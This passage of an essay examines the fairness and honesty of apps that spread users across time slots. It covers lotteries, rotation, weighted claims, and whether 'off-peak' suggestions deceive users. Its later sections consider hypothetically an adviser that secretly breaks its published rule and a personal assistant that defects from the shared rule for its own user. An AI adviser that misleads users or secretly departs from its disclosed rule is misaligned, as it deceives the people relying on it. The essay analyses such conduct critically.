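In the laboratory games, people often refused the worse of two slots even when refusing cost them money. If an app sends users to a bad time, they might object that the draw was unfair, or that the adviser knew the other slot was better and didn't tell them.

### Equal chances and unequal results

In the lottery for four travellers, each has an expected cost of about 2.70 before the draw. After the draw, one person's cost is always 4, and on most days someone else's is only 1.

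The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness concerns claims, which are reasons owed to a person for giving them a good. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* explains that, on this theory, equal claims should receive equal treatment, and fairness depends only on how people fare compared with one another, not on how much each gets. A lottery only partly meets this requirement, because everyone has the same chance but only some people get the good. Broome therefore considers a lottery fairer than giving the good to a favourite, but less fair than giving it to nobody.

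If all four travellers left four periods early, they would all arrive on time and have the same cost of 4 each. But the total cost would be 16 instead of 10.81, and nobody would gain, because no one's cost in the lottery ever exceeds 4. Broome accepts that other moral reasons can outweigh fairness in such cases.

In *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, the political theorist Peter Stone (2010) traces the main arguments for lotteries to a "sanitizing effect", meaning that a draw keeps bad reasons out of a decision. An app that chose who got the quiet slot could favour paying subscribers, or people who seemed likely to delete the app. A random draw prevents this if the app hasn't tilted the odds.

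Stone also counts efficiency as part of justice, so he would call it unjust as well as wasteful to make all four travellers leave early. A reviewer of his book *The Luck of the Draw* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks this overlooks a real loss, because someone who loses a draw they couldn't reasonably have avoided has suffered bad luck, and the result can be unfair even though holding the draw was right.

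Those arguments mostly concern goods such as a kidney, which one patient gets and another never does. A commuter who loses today's draw can win a later one, so an adviser can also try to even out the results over time.

### Fresh draws, fixed groups and rotation

With independent daily draws, differences between travellers even out slowly. In a five-day week, about 8 per cent of the travellers would be told only "3" or "4". Over 250 working days, about 95 per cent would have an average cost between 2.58 and 2.83.

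Ambrogio and colleagues call a rule fair if any two people making the same trip have the same chance of getting each message in each state. That definition covers a single day and doesn't require a new draw the next day. Suppose an adviser using the 70:10 rule divides its users into ten random groups when they sign up and never reshuffles them. On good days it sends the first seven groups to the peak, and on bad days only the first.

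| Permanent groups | Good day | Bad day | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | Peak | Peak | 0.90 |
| Six groups | Peak | Off-peak | 0.85 |
| Three groups | Off-peak | Off-peak | 1 |

Everyone had the same chance at sign-up, and the social cost is still 0.90. But the same three in ten users go off-peak every day, and once they notice, they have reason to ignore the recommendation, because their cost would be 0.90 if they always went at the peak.

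In *Good reasons for losers*, Spiekermann (2022) gives another argument for fresh draws, which is that an allocator should be able to tell the loser truthfully, "You could easily have won." After a coin toss, that is true of the loser as they are now. In one of his examples, an allocator settles a dispute between two 50-year-olds by looking up the lottery numbers that once assigned them to universities. The loser could have won only by getting a different number, going to a different city and becoming a rather different person. This objection is weaker against an app's sign-up groups, because an account number issued last month hasn't shaped anybody's life. The stronger objection to those groups is that the same people lose every day.

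Rotation equalises results faster than fresh random draws, but it works only when users would follow the day's schedule even if they could see all of it. The El Farol bar with 60 places meets this condition, because the schedule sends 60 people every week and nobody gains by disobeying. If the adviser draws 60 of the 100 names every week, then over five weeks about one person gets no invitation and about eight get five. If it instead forms five groups of 20 and leaves out a different pair of groups each week, everyone gets exactly three invitations.

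The four travellers can't use a rota, because their lottery needs the random order to hide which pattern is in use.

Economists and computer scientists have studied how fair turn-taking can be. *Perpetually Fair Assignments Via Balanced Sequences of Permutations* (2026) suggests that repetition should allow fair outcomes without money or chance. *Fairly taking turns* constructs schedules for two people in which neither would prefer the other's turns. For three people, it guarantees each at least a third of the total value as they judge it, and in general it offers only approximate fairness. *Who Picks First?* (2026) points out that rotation leaves a problem whenever the group changes. Someone who deletes the app after a run of early starts never gets the late starts that would have balanced them.

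The adviser could instead keep a record of what each user has given up. *Credit Fairness* (2026) describes three users who each own one unit of a shared resource in each of three rounds. Two of them want two units every round, while the third wants nothing until the last round and then wants six. A common sharing rule that ignores earlier rounds gives the first two users 4 units each in total and the third only 1. The paper proposes giving users priority in getting back what they lent earlier. A timing app could likewise favour users who had often gone off-peak, though it would also reward people who prefer off-peak times anyway.

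New users can arrive between the draw and the day itself. In *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*, Le Blevennec (2023) discusses a case about sailors and a single buoy, which applies equally well to a clinic with one quiet place. Ann and Ben enter a draw and Ben wins. Before the clinic tells him, Cara and Dan sign up. The table gives each person's overall chance of the place, counting both draws.

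| Second draw | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, Cara and Dan, with equal odds | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| All four, with equal odds | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Ben at 50 per cent, Cara and Dan at 25 each | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Giving Ben and the newcomers equal odds rewards people for signing up late. Giving all four equal odds removes that reward but ignores Ben's win, so Le Blevennec prefers to give Ben better odds. An adviser that suggests times every day can avoid the problem by closing the list before the draw and having latecomers wait until the next day.

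### People who can't take some slots

An equal chance of each slot is little help to a parent who can't leave before the school opens. Broome's general principle is that claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength, which may mean a weighted lottery when the good can't be divided. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that if one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save a finger, there should be no lottery. Piller agrees but argues that Broome's theory allows this, because simply satisfying the stronger claim is fairer than a weighted draw when claims are very unequal. When claims are nearly equal, he thinks a weighted lottery is reasonable. By this standard, the parent should get the later slot without a draw, while two people who would both just rather sleep in should draw lots for it.

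The adviser usually has only the users' word for how strong their claims are. In the earlier CRAB example, eight of ten users prefer 9:00, and the adviser moves two of them to 10:00. If six say that they can't come at any other time, the two flexible users move every day. Each then bears a burden of 13 minutes, compared with 12 for those who stay. If the six are telling the truth, that seems a small sacrifice for meeting much stronger claims. But the flexible pair never get their preferred time, and Broome insists that weaker claims deserve some satisfaction. *Who Picks First?* suggests compensating people without money, by letting those who get less in one respect choose earlier in another. The pair might have first choice of holiday appointments, for example.

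If the six are lying, honest users bear the whole burden. A random draw doesn't help, because it can only be fair relative to what people report. An employer who knows the shifts can check some claims, but a public app mostly can't.

Queues have a similar weakness. John and Millum argue in *First Come, First Served?* that allocating by waiting time is nearly as fair as an equal lottery when people are in relevantly similar circumstances. That condition isn't met when one person works a fixed shift and another can turn up at any hour.

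Weighted odds can also conflict with the obedience constraint. Suppose the adviser in the good-day example favours half its users by sending 90 per cent of them to the peak on good days, but only 50 per cent of the others. On bad days it still sends 10 per cent of each half there. A less favoured user who is told "off-peak" puts the chance of a good day at 36 per cent and expects a peak cost of 0.96, so they go to the peak instead.

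No obedient version of the 70:10 rule can favour one user over another with the same costs. Any user can go at the peak for an average cost of 0.90, so nobody will accept a higher expected cost. Since 0.90 is also the average over all users, nobody's expected cost can be lower either.

Sometimes the adviser doesn't need to know who has a strong claim. *Information Design for Congested Social Services* (Anunrojwong, Iyer and Manshadi, 2020) studies services such as urgent care centres, where some users have an acceptable alternative and others have none. The provider advises each arriving user to join the queue or leave. Users with no alternative join whatever the advice, so nobody has to prove their need, and the advice works by persuading more of the others to leave. Suggested times have the same advantage over compulsory ones because the parent can ignore a bad suggestion, as long as the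 adviser has allowed for some people doing so.

### Is it deception?

Under the 70:10 rule, the adviser tells 30 per cent of users "off-peak" on good days, though the peak would cost them 0.7 instead of 1. On bad days it tells 10 per cent "peak", which costs them 1.1 instead of 1. Over one good day and one bad day, 40 of every 200 messages send someone to what the adviser knows is the worse slot. The objection runs as follows:

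1. The adviser knows whether the day is good or bad.
2. It sends some users to a slot that it knows will cost them more that day.
3. Those users take the suggestion to mean that the slot is their best choice that day.
4. Anyone who steers people by giving them a belief they know to be false is deceiving them.
5. The adviser therefore deceives those users.

The rule makes the first two premises true, and disclosing it responds to the third. Someone who has read the rule knows that the other slot would be better that day for one in four "off-peak" messages and one in eight "peak" messages, so they don't take a suggestion as a promise about today. They also know that following it is never worse in expectation.

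A second reply is that withholding a fact differs from asserting a falsehood. An adviser who says "Your suggested time is off-peak" makes no claim about conditions, whereas one who says "the peak is busy today" on a good day is lying. The distinction is sound, but the "off-peak" message can still mislead. Users start out believing there is a 50 per cent chance of a good day, and the message lowers that to 25 per cent. On a good day, the adviser therefore knowingly moves the users who receive it further from the truth, which silence wouldn't do. A weather forecast can also mislead people, but the forecaster doesn't do it on purpose.

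Consent is a better defence. Patients in a drug trial agree not to be told whether they have the real pill, and they know the odds. Users of the 70:10 rule could make a similar agreement, and would have good reason to, because everyone's expected cost is 0.90 under the rule and 1 if the adviser tells everybody the truth. The adviser then wouldn't be deceiving anyone in the ordinary sense, although it would still deliberately mislead some users on particular days.

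This defence fails for users who never learn the rule. They will probably take "off-peak" to mean "off-peak is best for you today", as in the third premise, and a paragraph in the terms of service won't change that. The adviser could put a line beside the suggestion: "We spread people out. About one time in four, the peak would have been better for you." In theory this does no harm, because the calculation already assumes that users know the rule, but some people might refuse to go off-peak after reading the line.

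The same standard applies to vague forecasts. The private random numbers that Mareček and colleagues first proposed are false statements about yesterday's waits unless the adviser labels them as altered. In their example, the numbers also work only because users believe them. The ranges they proposed later, from the lowest to the highest recent wait, are true. They also define a looser version in which the adviser may publish any range within those limits. If recent waits ran from 20 to 100 minutes, the adviser could then announce "20 to 30", which is within the limits but leaves out the days with longer waits. A range is honest if the adviser states what it covers, and a label such as "lowest and highest wait in the last ten days" leaves little room to mislead.

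It is harder to defend the simulated adviser that steered learning programs with changing signals on grounds of consent, because users who found out how it worked would have had reason to take the shortcut.

### Whether users can trust the published rule

Disclosure helps only if the adviser does what it has disclosed. Suppose it secretly sends half of its users to the peak on good days and nobody on bad days. As the earlier calculation showed, users would have no reason to follow this advice if they knew about the split. The published rule is also false, so the adviser can't claim that it is only withholding information.

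One user would find this hard to detect. Over 20 good days, an honest adviser would tell them "off-peak" six times on average, and the dishonest one ten times. A user who raised the alarm at ten or more would wrongly accuse an honest adviser about 5 per cent of the time and catch the dishonest one only 59 per cent of the time. If 50 users compared their messages after a single good day, they could catch the dishonest adviser 90 per cent of the time with the same risk of a false alarm. They would have to do this after travelling, because comparing messages beforehand would reveal what kind of day it was. To make checking easier, an adviser could publish each day's totals the next morning.

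Anunrojwong and colleagues suggest that a social service provider is more likely to keep its commitment because it wants less congestion, as its users do before they arrive. This is only partly reassuring, since in the good-day example the adviser is tempted to break the rule out of concern for the users' total cost. A public agency therefore needs an audit as much as a company does.

### What an adviser owes its own user

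The obedience constraint is also the condition under which a loyal assistant could relay a suggestion. Suppose a city sends out the 70:10 suggestions, and each user has a personal assistant that sees only that user's message. If the message is "off-peak", the assistant can't expect to do better for its user by choosing the peak, so it can follow the suggestion and remain loyal to its user while the crowd's load still spreads.

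The assistant faces a conflict when it also knows the state. If it sees "off-peak" on a day that it knows to be good, going to the peak would save its user 0.3. This benefit would disappear if every assistant did the same, as with the rival app that told its members the truth. Users might therefore prefer that all assistants keep to the rule, yet each user would do slightly better if only their own assistant broke it. A promise to keep to the rule is easier to believe from an assistant that has no access to the state.

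At a minimum, an adviser that spreads users across time slots shouldn't describe its suggestion as the best time for the user. Finding the best time for one person is a different service from choosing times that lower the average wait for everyone, and a user can reasonably want either.

The duty is stricter when some users lose on average. Anunrojwong and colleagues look for advice that benefits both people who have alternatives and people who don't, but they note that a provider could also help one group at the other's expense. A public clinic might justify favouring patients who have nowhere else to go. An assistant working for someone who has an alternative can't assume that its user agrees to this, so it should ask before taking part.

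Users may also ask whether the peak will be quiet today. Answering "no" when it will be quiet would be a lie, whatever rule the adviser has published. The adviser can decline to answer, but it must also decline when the peak will be busy, or users could infer from a refusal that it will be quiet.

Refusing to tell users the truth is hard to defend if they have a medical appointment or a flight to catch, and the adviser can make some exceptions with little harm. Suppose each user may learn the truth on one day in ten, and a tenth of the crowd does so on any given day. If the adviser adjusts its rule so that about 66 per cent of all users go to the peak on good days and 15 per cent on bad days, the others still have reason to follow their suggestions. The social cost is 0.900, compared with 0.896 under the best private rule without exceptions. The limit is necessary because a user's expected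 cost is 0.83 on days when they ask, instead of 0.91, so without it everybody would ask every day.
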